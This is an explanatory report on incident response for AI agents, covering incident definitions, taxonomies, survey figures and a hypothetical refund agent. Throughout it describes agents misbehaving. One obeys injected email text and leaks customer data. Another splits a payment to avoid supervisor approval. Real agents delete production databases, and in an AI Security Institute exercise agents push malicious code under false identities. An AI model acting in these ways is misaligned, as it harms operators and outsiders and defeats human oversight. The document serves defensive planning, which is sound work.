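# Incident response plans for AI agents: unauthorised behaviour, malicious outputs and failures of human oversight

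## Why a plan written for data breaches misses AI agent incidents

An incident response plan is a written procedure for recognising, ranking, stopping, investigating, repairing and reporting incidents. The practice is old in computer security. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) back to 1991. The plans that grew out of this tradition are mostly written for cases where an intruder breaks in and steals data or locks it up. The responders find the intruder, close the way in and restore the systems.

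An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools, with limited human direction. A tool is any function, program or outside service the agent can call, such as email, a database or a payment system. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its task, access and limits. An agent can do damage using valid credentials and without any intruder, which a plan for data breaches covers badly.

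### How a refund agent works

A retailer might let an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a $250 coffee machine has stopped working and asks for a refund. Ordinary program code around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, sends the model the customer's message, the retailer's standing instructions (refund faulty goods within 30 days of delivery) and a list of available tools. The model returns a structured request for the customer's order record. The scaffolding then calls the order system and presents the agent's credential, a secret key that identifies the agent much as a password identifies an employee. The order system returns the price and the delivery date, which was 12 days ago. The scaffolding passes these to the model, which returns a second request, for a $250 refund.

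The only human approval in this path is for refunds above $300, which wait for a supervisor. Smaller refunds go straight through, so the scaffolding calls the payment system, which checks that the key is genuine and has permission to issue refunds. It does not check whether the retailer owes the customer anything. The money goes out, the ledger records the payment, and the model writes the customer a note. The agent's activity log contains the prompts, the model's replies and the tool calls, if the operator chose to keep them. The payment system's log contains the key, amount and time, but no reason for the payment.

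*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to faults in any of these parts, including the scaffolding and the tools as well as the model. This makes investigations longer than for simpler AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an event in a conventional AI system may involve only one input and one output, while an agent incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. Even the coffee machine example involved three model calls and two tool calls.

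### The ordinary response cycle

The 2012 edition of NIST's guide, Special Publication 800-61, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Some organisations divide the same work into six stages, as in IAPP's *AI incident response plans*. When a thief uses a stolen password, the team notices the odd login, disables the account (containment), removes whatever the thief installed (eradication), restores damaged files from backup (recovery) and then works out how the thief got the password.

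*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of that guide, drops the circular model. According to Revision 3, incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and teams usually finished with them in a day or two, but incidents now come often and recovery can take weeks or months. The guide therefore organises the work under the six Functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy and responsibilities, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Teams feed lessons back into all six Functions as they arise, instead of waiting for a review at the end.

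Revision 3 lists outcomes, marks each as high, medium or low priority for incident response, and leaves organisations to write their own procedures. Nelson and colleagues judged that the details of step-by-step instructions change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed document. An operator can therefore follow the guide faithfully and still have no procedure for AI agent incidents.

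The cycle depends on what counts as an incident. An event is anything observable that happens on a computing asset, such as a login. Under the US statute that the guide quotes, an event becomes an incident when it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. Confidentiality means that only entitled people can read the data, integrity means that nobody alters it improperly, and availability means that systems work when people need them. The definition also covers violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. But in all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give, including ransomware and phishing, an attacker takes the action.

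### Forty wrong refunds

One busy Monday, the retailer's order system starts limiting lookups and returns some orders with the delivery date left blank. (Ezell and colleagues describe a milder version of this fault, in which a support agent gives generic advice whenever rate limits stop it from reading the order history.) The model treats a missing date as a recent one. By evening, the agent has refunded 40 customers $250 each, $10,000 in total, for coffee machines that were long past the 30-day limit. The customers asked in good faith, and no supervisor saw the refunds because each was below the $300 review threshold.

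| Breach alarm | What sets it off | What happened on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Login alert | A failed password, a strange place or hour | The agent used its own key from its usual server |
| Malware scan | Known malicious code | No new program ran |
| Data-loss alert | Large or unusual transfers of data | Money left the company, data did not |
| Uptime monitor | A service that stops | Orders and payments both kept running |
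| Volume rule | Far more transactions than normal | 40 wrong refunds sat among several hundred good ones |

A tightly tuned fraud rule might have caught the last of these, but standard correlation rules would not. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* explains that these rules fire on volume, velocity or known attack patterns, and an agent can overstep its authority without showing any of these. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 also warned that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

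Suppose an accountant spots the refunds on Tuesday and calls the security team. Is this an incident? Nobody read data they should not have, and no service went down. Someone could argue for integrity, but the ledger is accurate, since it records 40 payments that really took place. That leaves the clause on policy violations, and a retailer whose acceptable use policy covers only employees has no rule to point to. (Three US agencies have since published a separate definition for cases where the AI system is the source of the harm, with unauthorised financial transactions among the examples, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports.)

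If the team uses the breach plan anyway, its steps won't fit the incident. One step is to disable the compromised account, but nobody has compromised the account, and disabling it would stop the good refunds along with the bad. There is no malware to remove. Restoring the ledger from backup would make it inaccurate, because it would omit refunds that have already been paid. The notification page covers only people whose data leaked.

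The team needs to know which of Monday's refunds were wrong, what input the model had for each one, which version of the model and instructions was running, and who may switch the agent off. Most importantly, it needs the authority record, the operator's written statement of the agent's task, permitted actions, forbidden actions and required approvals. Without that record, the team has no agreed standard for judging whether a refund was wrong. SC Media lists six things to preserve: the prompt and context, the inventory of tools, the action log, the record of authority and delegation, the trail of outputs and their effects, and a snapshot of the configuration. Many firms would struggle with the more basic task of telling an agent's actions from a person's. In *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey report from the Cloud Security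 Alliance, an industry association, 68% of organisations could not do this clearly.

### What a plan for agents has to allow for

Breach responders start by looking for an adversary. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a weakness and an operator who suffers for it. An agent incident may have no attacker, as the Gartner analyst Craig Porter told his firm's 2026 security summit, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. Porter also repeated a Gartner forecast that internal breaches of company policy will account for at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions through 2026, a time limit given on Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* page. The forecast groups employees who share too much with a chatbot with agents that go wrong by themselves, so operators cannot use it to estimate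 how often agents misbehave.

An attacker could also have caused the same 40 refunds through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The ledger would look identical, so a plan has to let the team act before they know whether there was an attack.

Actions the agent has already completed also cause harm. PocketOS, which sells software to automotive businesses, lost its production database and backups when an agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted them. Its chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* Cutting off the agent's access afterwards does not restore what it deleted. Somebody has to list what the agent did and undo each action where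 possible. For the retailer, that means deciding whether to ask 40 customers for their money back.

Replaying an agent incident may not reproduce it. In ordinary software the same input gives the same bad output, so a team can find the defect, patch it and show that the patch works. Microsoft warns that a model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, and that the cause may lie in a mixture of training data, context and user input, with no single faulty line of code. Agents make this worse because they combine tools and data sources as they run. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. The retailer's engineers could feed Monday's messages back to the agent on Wednesday, with the order system healthy again, and watch it refuse all 40, but that would prove very little. Investigators therefore need logs that the operator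 decided to keep before the incident, and the team has to monitor a repair for a period as well as test it.

AI agents can also cause harm faster than people can review it. Microsoft says a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. Gartner (2026) raises the same concern about the most autonomous agents, where people review exceptions and logs instead of single decisions, and recommends circuit breakers that halt an agent when it crosses a set threshold. Both are practitioners' judgements without measurements, but the arithmetic of the refund example supports them. A breaker that tripped on the fifth refund with a blank delivery date would have limited the loss to $1,250, although someone would have had to anticipate blank dates. Few firms have such a control in place. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked what happens if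 an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents said a person must approve the action, 24% said the system must log it, and only 11% said they block it automatically.

The old cycle is still useful, and Microsoft's advice keeps much of it: one person in clear command, containment before investigation, and no penalty for raising the alarm early. NIST has not settled how much to change. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient, and Nelson asked which real incidents would justify new guidance. The workshop report favoured change, warning that life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete". According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST now plans to update SP 800-61 with a part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and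 unintended actions, with no deadline for either. The refund case would belong in the second part, which may never be written, so for now operators will have to write their own guidance for such cases.

### How common agent incidents are

The most widely quoted figure comes from an online survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one "AI agent-related" incident in the previous 12 months. The Cloud Security Alliance ran the survey in January 2026 and received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts handled the data. Data exposure was the most common consequence (61%), ahead of operational disruption (43%) and financial loss (35%).

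Reports of the figure describe the incidents differently. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* describes a security incident involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which covers a narrower kind of incident but a wider range of systems than the original wording. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* calls them cybersecurity incidents, and IT Brew wrote as if each incident had caused all three harms. The Alliance's announcement does not define an incident. It also reports that no respondent escaped material business impact, which is odd if the question covered small mishaps as well as large ones.

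A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by another security company, Zenity, found that 47% of organisations had had an agent security incident and 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. The 18-point gap between two surveys from the same body suggests that the results depend heavily on the question and the sample. Both sponsors sell products that address the problem, so they have an interest in high figures. But the figures may also be too low, because 82% of respondents in the Token Security survey had discovered agents they did not know they had, and organisations can't report incidents from agents they have not found. Agent incidents do seem to be common among firms that use agents, but these surveys can't be used to estimate a rate per agent or per task, or how many of the incidents involved an attacker.

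Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2028 a quarter of enterprise generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the likely total above 80.

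### Five kinds of agent incident

Unauthorised behaviour is any action outside the task or authority that the operator gave the agent, even if its credentials allowed it. Overly permissive access means permissions wider than the task needs. It can lead to tool misuse, such as when a refund agent that can also edit bank details changes them. A malicious output is content that serves to attack, deceive or defraud its recipient, whatever caused the agent to produce it. Vendor misbehaviour is a supplier's act or omission that breaches its duties or makes an agent unsafe, such as replacing the model without notice. An oversight failure occurs when a person or team meant to review, watch or stop an agent does not do so, or cannot do so effectively.

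One event can fall into several of these categories. The 40 refunds were unauthorised behaviour because the operator's instructions ruled out refunds after 30 days. They were also an oversight failure if somebody at the retailer was supposed to be checking Monday's payments.

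## How an AI agent incident is defined and sorted into categories

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 and uses a working definition that covers events that caused harm or could have done so. An operator writing a response plan therefore has to choose a definition, and that choice determines which events reach the response team. The US statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident is based on information security and policy violations. The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is based on harm, while one that three US agencies published in October 2026 is based on what the agent did.

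### The US statute and the OECD

An imminent threat is enough to meet either half of the statutory definition that Nelson and colleagues quote. The definition requires neither actual damage nor an attacker. An agent that leaves all data intact can still cause an incident if it breaks a law or one of the operator's security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

Nelson and colleagues apply this test only to adverse cybersecurity events, the only adverse events their guide covers. They call any event with a negative consequence an adverse event, whatever its cause, and include power failures and natural disasters. They note that a team often needs further analysis to tell whether an adverse cybersecurity event is an incident. The retailer's 40 wrong refunds are clearly an adverse event, but whether they are a cybersecurity event is debatable. A security team that decides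 they are not will never consider the policy clause.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from harm instead. Their OECD paper draws on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and on over 18 months of deliberation among experts and policymakers, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

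- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property, so the refunds qualify. The definition also covers deliberate misuse, uses the system's makers never intended, and events that arise when agents interact. It applies regardless of who, if anyone, told the agent to act.

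An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to one of the same harms. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, while the 2025 paper on reporting systems counts them as incidents, so totals under the two schemes would not be comparable. Perset and Aranda define a serious AI incident as one that involves a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or serious harm of the other kinds. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

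An ordinary AI incident has no minimum size. One mistaken $250 refund counts because it is a financial harm. A busy retailer that opened a case for each one would soon have more cases than it could handle. Small incidents can also add up to a serious one, which is why the definition includes a series of events. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means, and each operator has to decide too.

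A bigger weakness of the OECD scheme for agents is that it treats an event that harms nobody as at most a hazard, even if most operators would want to know about it immediately. An example is an agent that switches off its own activity log for an hour and does nothing else.

### What counts as an "SI control incident"

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a voluntary document with a definition that fits this kind of event. A recent executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term does not imply that an agent is more capable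 than people.

According to National Law Review, an SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

The word "significant" excludes trivial departures, such as a refund agent writing customers longer notes than its instructions allow. Neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA, which also covered the document, gives a threshold, so an operator that adopts the definition should set one in advance. The word describes the action, which suggests that the threshold should not depend on money alone. For example, an agent that copies its credentials to an outside server has done something serious even if nobody uses them.

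An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Nobody told the refund agent to treat a blank date as a recent one, so Monday's wrong refunds were uninstructed. Broad goals make this harder to judge. A manager might tell the agent to clear the refund queue by Friday, and the agent might approve every request without checking. The manager set the goal but did not choose that method. National Law Review frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and on that reading these approvals are probably uninstructed too.

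The action also has to "compromise" a limit. If the agent tries to issue a $5,000 refund and the payment system blocks it, the attempt is not a control incident, though it may be a near-miss.

Explicit limits are the ones the operator has stated, such as the 30-day rule. Implicit limits follow from the task but aren't written down. Few retailers would think to forbid a refund agent from emailing journalists, but an agent that does so has plainly gone beyond its task. The definition includes implicit limits, so an operator can't dismiss an event just because no rule mentioned it. However, people have to decide afterwards what the task implied, and they may disagree, especially if money or blame depends on the answer. A detailed authority record makes these disputes less likely.

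The reference to human oversight covers events that a test based on harm would miss. Suppose the retailer owes a customer $500 for two faulty machines, and the agent pays it as two refunds of $250, each below the $300 threshold for approval. The customer receives the right amount and the retailer pays only what it owes, but the supervisor never sees a payment that needed approval. If the split is significant, it is a control incident, and a worrying one, because an agent that has avoided the supervisor's approval once can do so again to pay out money the retailer does not owe.

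The agencies' examples go beyond computer security. They include unauthorised financial transactions, uses of physical machinery and contact with outsiders, as well as exploiting a weakness created by human error.

A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This is narrower than an OECD hazard, which only has to be something that could plausibly lead to harm and can be an ongoing circumstance rather than an event.

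### Why prompt injection counts as an instruction

If an attacker hides a command in an email and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. They take the same view of a backdoored model, which somebody has built to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. Neither case is a control incident, because an adversary directed the agent.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident as defined in statute, in which a system or its information is the target. An injected command is an attack on the agent, so it falls under the statutory definition, and security teams already have procedures for attacks. The distinction also helps a laboratory work out what went wrong. If an agent breaks its limits with no attacker involved, the fault probably lies in its training, instructions or environment, and other copies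 of the model may do the same. If the agent obeyed a planted command, the laboratory learns mainly about its defences. Some events fit both definitions, such as when an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's server.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, objects that the document overlooks the organisations harmed. About half of the roughly 30 recently disclosed laboratory cases reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations that the article lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Tens of thousands of enterprises also use what a handful of laboratories build. An agent that obeys a planted command is an obvious danger to these enterprises, but the definition excludes it.

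CISA says the agencies' guidance is for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as The Vanguard USA reports. The document says only that its practices may also apply to deployers. NIST has said it plans to work on agentic systems in later phases, according to TechRadar.

This reply is more convincing for deployers than for victims. A deployer whose agent obeys a planted command has had a cybersecurity incident under the existing statute and can handle it as one. But the disclosed cases that hurt outsiders began in training or evaluation, which the document covers. The TechRadar article does give outsiders some definition by advising them to treat such an event as an intrusion and report it, but the laboratory and the victim then file the same event under different names. The laboratory can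 see what its agent said and which tools it called, but only the victim can see what those calls did, so an investigator needs to match the two records.

A deployer that copies the definition into its own plan also can't tell whether it has a control incident until it learns whether somebody planted a command, and at first nobody will know. It is safer to define the incident by what the agent did and to record separately who or what prompted it. The term "unauthorised behaviour" works this way because, unlike "uninstructed action", it includes actions that an attacker caused.

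### The split that NIST is considering

NIST may eventually write definitions for deployers. Its plan to update SP 800-61 comes from Internal Report 8621, which was published in November 2026 and summarises the May workshop. MeriTalk reports that Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A separate document would cover highly capable agents that go outside their task in training and evaluation, a description that fits the October practices. Workshop participants also discussed the need for consistent terms when classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

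Raunak and Cihon had proposed a similar division in their workshop slides. Their category "AI under attack" covers incidents in which AI is the object, including prompt injection, model theft, poisoned training data and compromised suppliers. Their category "misuse or malfunction" covers incidents in which AI is the subject, including criminals using a model to help build a weapon, a model inventing false statements, failures in critical infrastructure, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its designers wanted.

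The working definitions on those slides could exclude an ordinary commercial failure with no attacker, such as the 40 coffee machine refunds. For attacks, Raunak and Cihon use a definition from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. It applies the statute's test of confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI systems and to other systems that they enable or create, but it omits the clause on policy violations. Without that clause, the refunds could not qualify as a cybersecurity incident and would have to count as misuse or malfunction, which requires that an AI system caused harm. The slides suggest that NIST might count only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. The refunds threaten neither, so they would not fit any category if NIST adopted both definitions in this narrow form. MeriTalk's description of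 Part B is broader, and NIST says the scope will change with feedback.

Nelson noted at the same workshop that the playbook's definition also excludes the use of AI to write more convincing phishing emails, because the attacker uses the AI to deceive people and does not attack the AI itself.

### Four events under three definitions

Four events at the retailer show how much depends on the definition.

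- The agent pays Monday's 40 wrong refunds, worth $10,000.
- An engineer leaves the agent with an administrator token, a credential that gives full control of the order system. The agent never uses it.
- A customer's email contains hidden text telling the agent to send the order histories of 200 other customers to an outside address. The agent sends them.
- On a Saturday, the agent tries to change a customer's bank details without any instruction to do so. The payment system refuses and raises an alert, which nobody reads until Monday.

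| Event | US statute | OECD | SI control definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | Incident only if a written policy covers the agent | Incident, because the retailer lost money | Incident if $10,000 of wrong refunds is significant |
| Unused administrator token | Incident only if it breaks a security policy, such as a rule on minimum access | Hazard | Probably neither incident nor near-miss, because the agent did nothing |
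| Injected email command | Incident, because customers' data lost its confidentiality | Incident if the leak breached the customers' legal rights | Not a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| Unread alert | Incident if it breaks a written procedure or the attempt broke a policy | Hazard | The attempt is a near-miss, but the failure to read the alert is not |

Under the statute, only the injected email is clearly an incident. Whether the other events count depends on the retailer's written policies, so operators can easily fix this without action by NIST. If the retailer extends its acceptable use policy to agents, requires each agent to have only the access it needs, and sets a deadline for reading alerts, all four events become incidents under the existing definition.

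These incidents don't all need the same response. Someone has to remove the token, check that nothing has used it and note how it got there, which might take an hour. The injected email may require lawyers and letters to 200 people. A broad definition works only if the plan also ranks events by severity, because otherwise staff will soon learn to avoid calling anything an incident.

The unread alert fits the agencies' definition worst, because the definition concerns the agent's actions. The attempt to change the bank details would be a near-miss whether or not anybody read the alert. A team that records only the agent's behaviour will file this as a blocked attempt and may overlook that nobody was watching the agent all weekend.

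### How published lists sort incidents

Once a team has accepted an event as an incident, it has to classify it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence required for each of OWASP's ten entries. CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Australia, the UK, Canada and New Zealand give a shorter list of concerns in their joint guidance on agents, which TechTarget's *News brief* summarises. The table matches these lists, and NIST's proposed division, with the five categories used here.

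| Category here | OWASP's agentic top ten | National cyber agencies' concerns | NIST's proposed division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised behaviour | Rogue agents; agent goal hijack | Behavioural misalignment | Malfunction, or AI under attack if somebody planted a command |
| Overly permissive access and tool misuse | Identity and privilege abuse; tool misuse and exploitation; unexpected code execution | Privilege creep; expanded attack surfaces | AI under attack, but only once somebody exploits the access |
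| Malicious outputs | Human-agent trust exploitation, in part | No direct match | Misuse or malfunction |
| Vendor misbehaviour | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, in part | No direct match | AI under attack, if somebody compromised the supplier |
| Oversight failures | Human-agent trust exploitation, in part | Obscured event records | No direct match |

Privilege creep means that an agent's permissions pile up over time, and an attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could get in.

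Three of OWASP's entries are missing from the table: memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. They describe how a fault gets into a system or spreads through it, so they could contribute to an event in any row.

The partial matches reflect OWASP's focus on security. Its supply chain entry covers hostile, compromised or tampered components, but not a supplier that replaces a model without notice or discloses a fault late. Its entry on human trust covers a person who acts on a wrong or deceptive output, but not a reviewer who never looked, so the unread alert has no obvious place in the list.

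In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, repeats a simpler scheme from a 2021 white paper. It divides AI failures into unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions, discrimination and user error, and intentional ones, such as backdoors and poisoned data. The scheme is easy to remember, but a team can't use it until the team knows whether there was an attacker.

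### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

Kumar and colleagues applied the OWASP list to public cases. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Of these, 36 fell outside the scope of OWASP's list, mostly because they involved perception or planning failures in physical machines without generative AI.

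The other 451 records all received at least one OWASP code, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, complete coverage does not validate the categories. Kumar and colleagues wrote rules to assign the codes, and 175 records have codes from those rules alone. The entry for rogue agents is also broad enough to cover most harmful actions outside an agent's scope.

Of the 451 records, 350 (78%) carry more than one code, and the average is 2.14 codes per record. The refund case would probably get two. It is tool misuse because the agent used a legitimate payment tool unsafely within its privileges, and it fits what OWASP calls a rogue agent because the agent acted harmfully outside its authorised scope.

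Only 184 of the registry's 487 records (38%) involved harm to a real party. Of the 285 records that came from research demonstrations or from vulnerabilities reported to the supplier, just five involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues give two cases from 2025 that illustrate the difference between an incident and a hazard under the OECD's definitions. A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which is an incident because it caused real loss. Researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, which is a hazard because they documented no harm to any customer.

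The registry supports planning for events without attackers. Among its records of generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 81 involved real harm. Of these, 34 had no adversary and 44 were attacks seen in actual use. These counts don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many failures stayed private. One person assigned the original labels, a second checked them but did not work independently, and the employer of Kumar and colleagues sells security products for agents. Even so, a plan that covers only attacks would not have applied to about two-fifths of these harmful cases.

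### Recording cause, conduct, safeguard and harm separately

The categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an event, and a better list would not change that. Unauthorised behaviour and malicious outputs concern what the agent did. Overly permissive access and oversight failures concern the protections that should have limited the agent or caught its mistake. Vendor misbehaviour often explains why the event happened. None of the five categories describes the harm. A team that has to pick one label will lose most of this information, so it should record four things in separate fields: what the agent did, which protections failed, why the event happened and what harm it caused.

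Cause is whatever led the agent to act, such as a planted command, a faulty tool, a supplier's change or the model's own choice. Conduct is what the agent did, compared with its authority record. The failed safeguard is the permission, threshold, monitor or person that should have prevented the event or caught it sooner. Harm covers who lost what, whether the loss is actual or only possible, and whether anyone can reverse it, which *Name it to tame it* lists among the dimensions of harm. The four events at the retailer would look like this:

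| Event | Cause | Conduct | Failed safeguard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | Blank delivery dates, which the model treated as recent | Paid 40 refunds outside the 30-day rule | No check for missing dates | $10,000, partly recoverable |
| Unused administrator token | An engineer left it in place after setup | None | No review of the agent's access | None yet, but the order system was at risk |
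| Injected email command | An attacker's hidden text | Sent 200 order histories to an outsider | No limit on whom the agent could email | Loss of privacy, which nobody can reverse |
| Unread alert | Unknown | Tried to change bank details | Nobody read the alert for two days | None, because the payment system refused |

The team can usually record the agent's conduct and some of the harm on the first day and leave the cause as "unknown". If investigators later find a planted command, they change only that field. Under a scheme that sorts incidents into attacks and accidents, they would have to reclassify the whole event.

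An operator can also use the same record to apply several definitions. The harm field shows whether the event is an OECD incident or only a hazard, and the cause and conduct fields show whether it might be an SI control incident. An operator that answers to different bodies can then work from one investigation. The safeguard field is useful over a longer period, since five unrelated incidents may trace back to the same missing check.

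Four fields take longer to complete than one while the team is busy, and each alert still has to go to someone specific. In the registry, Kumar and colleagues store each record's dominant code first and list the others after it. An operator could likewise name one main category to decide who takes the case, and keep the four fields for the investigation.

Separate fields will not resolve every disagreement. Even with written rules, Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. But the uncertainty stays in that one field, so they could test how much it mattered. When they left out the debatable cases, the share of agent-caused records with real harm fell only from 33% to 32%.

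Outsiders can rarely fill in the safeguard field later. For 390 of the 487 records, public sources did not show whether any safeguard worked, and Kumar and colleagues could not establish what access to tools the agent had for any of them. Usually only the operator knows these details, and it has to record them while the logs still exist.

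## Unauthorised behaviour: actions outside the agent's task or authority

The 40 coffee machine refunds were easy to call unauthorised because the retailer had a written 30-day rule, but most operators have no written rule for most of what an agent might do. They can fill that gap by writing an authority record before the agent starts work.

### What goes into an authority record

The US agencies' October practices ask operators to define the intended security boundaries and scope of actions for each agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Seven fields are enough for this. Suppose the retailer wants to know why so many of its coffee machines break, and sets up a research agent to find out. The agent's authority record could fit on one page:

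| Field | Entry for the research agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the most common faults in the $250 coffee machine and write a report for the buying manager |
| Permitted methods | Search public web pages, read customers' return notes, run calculations |
| Forbidden outcomes | Anyone outside the company receives a message; any company record changes; a customer's name appears in the report; the agent logs in with a credential that the retailer did not issue to it |
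| Systems in bounds | The web tool, a read-only copy of the returns database, one folder for drafts |
| Spending limit | $50 in search and computing fees, no purchases |
| Approvals | The buying manager must approve any exception in writing. Web pages and other agents cannot give approval |
| Expiry | 30 November at 18:00, or delivery of the report if that comes first |

The field for forbidden outcomes covers methods nobody thought of. If the retailer banned only email, the agent could still use the contact form on the manufacturer's website. A ban on contacting outsiders covers both. If a permitted method leads to a forbidden outcome, the prohibition should take precedence.

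The expiry date matters because credentials often remain valid after the task ends. If the agent is still running in December, it has no authority to do anything, even if its key still works. The retailer should also keep every version of the record with the time it took effect, since responders will need the version that applied when the agent acted.

An operator who writes "no purchases" in a record still needs technical controls, because the written rule does not itself stop a payment. National Law Review reports that the agencies advise designing these controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in them.

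### Permitted by the controls or intended by the operator

An agent's access controls may allow an action that its task does not include. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. Its account might be able to do both. Responders therefore have to check separately whether the controls allowed the action and whether the task included it.

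| | Inside the task | Outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| Controls allow it | The research agent reads return notes | The agent writes to the manufacturer through a website form |
| Controls forbid it | The agent requests the return notes for March, but the database refuses because an engineer set the wrong dates | The agent tries to open the payroll folder, and the file system refuses |

An agent that gets around a control belongs in the bottom row even if it succeeds at its task, because the operator set the control to stop it.

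An agent that can't finish its task by proper means may look for improper ones, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. The wrong dates in the database could therefore lead to unauthorised behaviour, even though they look like a simple fault for an engineer to fix.

Actions that the controls allow but the task does not include are the hardest to detect. The attempt to access the payroll folder leaves a refusal in a log, and the retailer can set an alert for refusals. The message to the manufacturer leaves only a successful web request, made with the same key and tool as hundreds of legitimate ones. The web tool has no information about the agent's task, so a person or a second program has to read what the agent sent and compare it with the authority record. Overly permissive access lets more of these actions through.

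The agencies suggest placing canaries, decoys such as a fake password file that no legitimate task would touch. They could catch an agent exploring systems outside its bounds, but they would not catch one sending a message to a real manufacturer.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found examples of this kind in July 2026. It gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. According to Eurasia Review, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people, across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had disabled some safeguards, so these figures are not a failure rate for ordinary products.

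### Comparing an action with the record

Suppose the research agent sends its message to the manufacturer at 15:10 on 17 November. A responder can check it in four steps.

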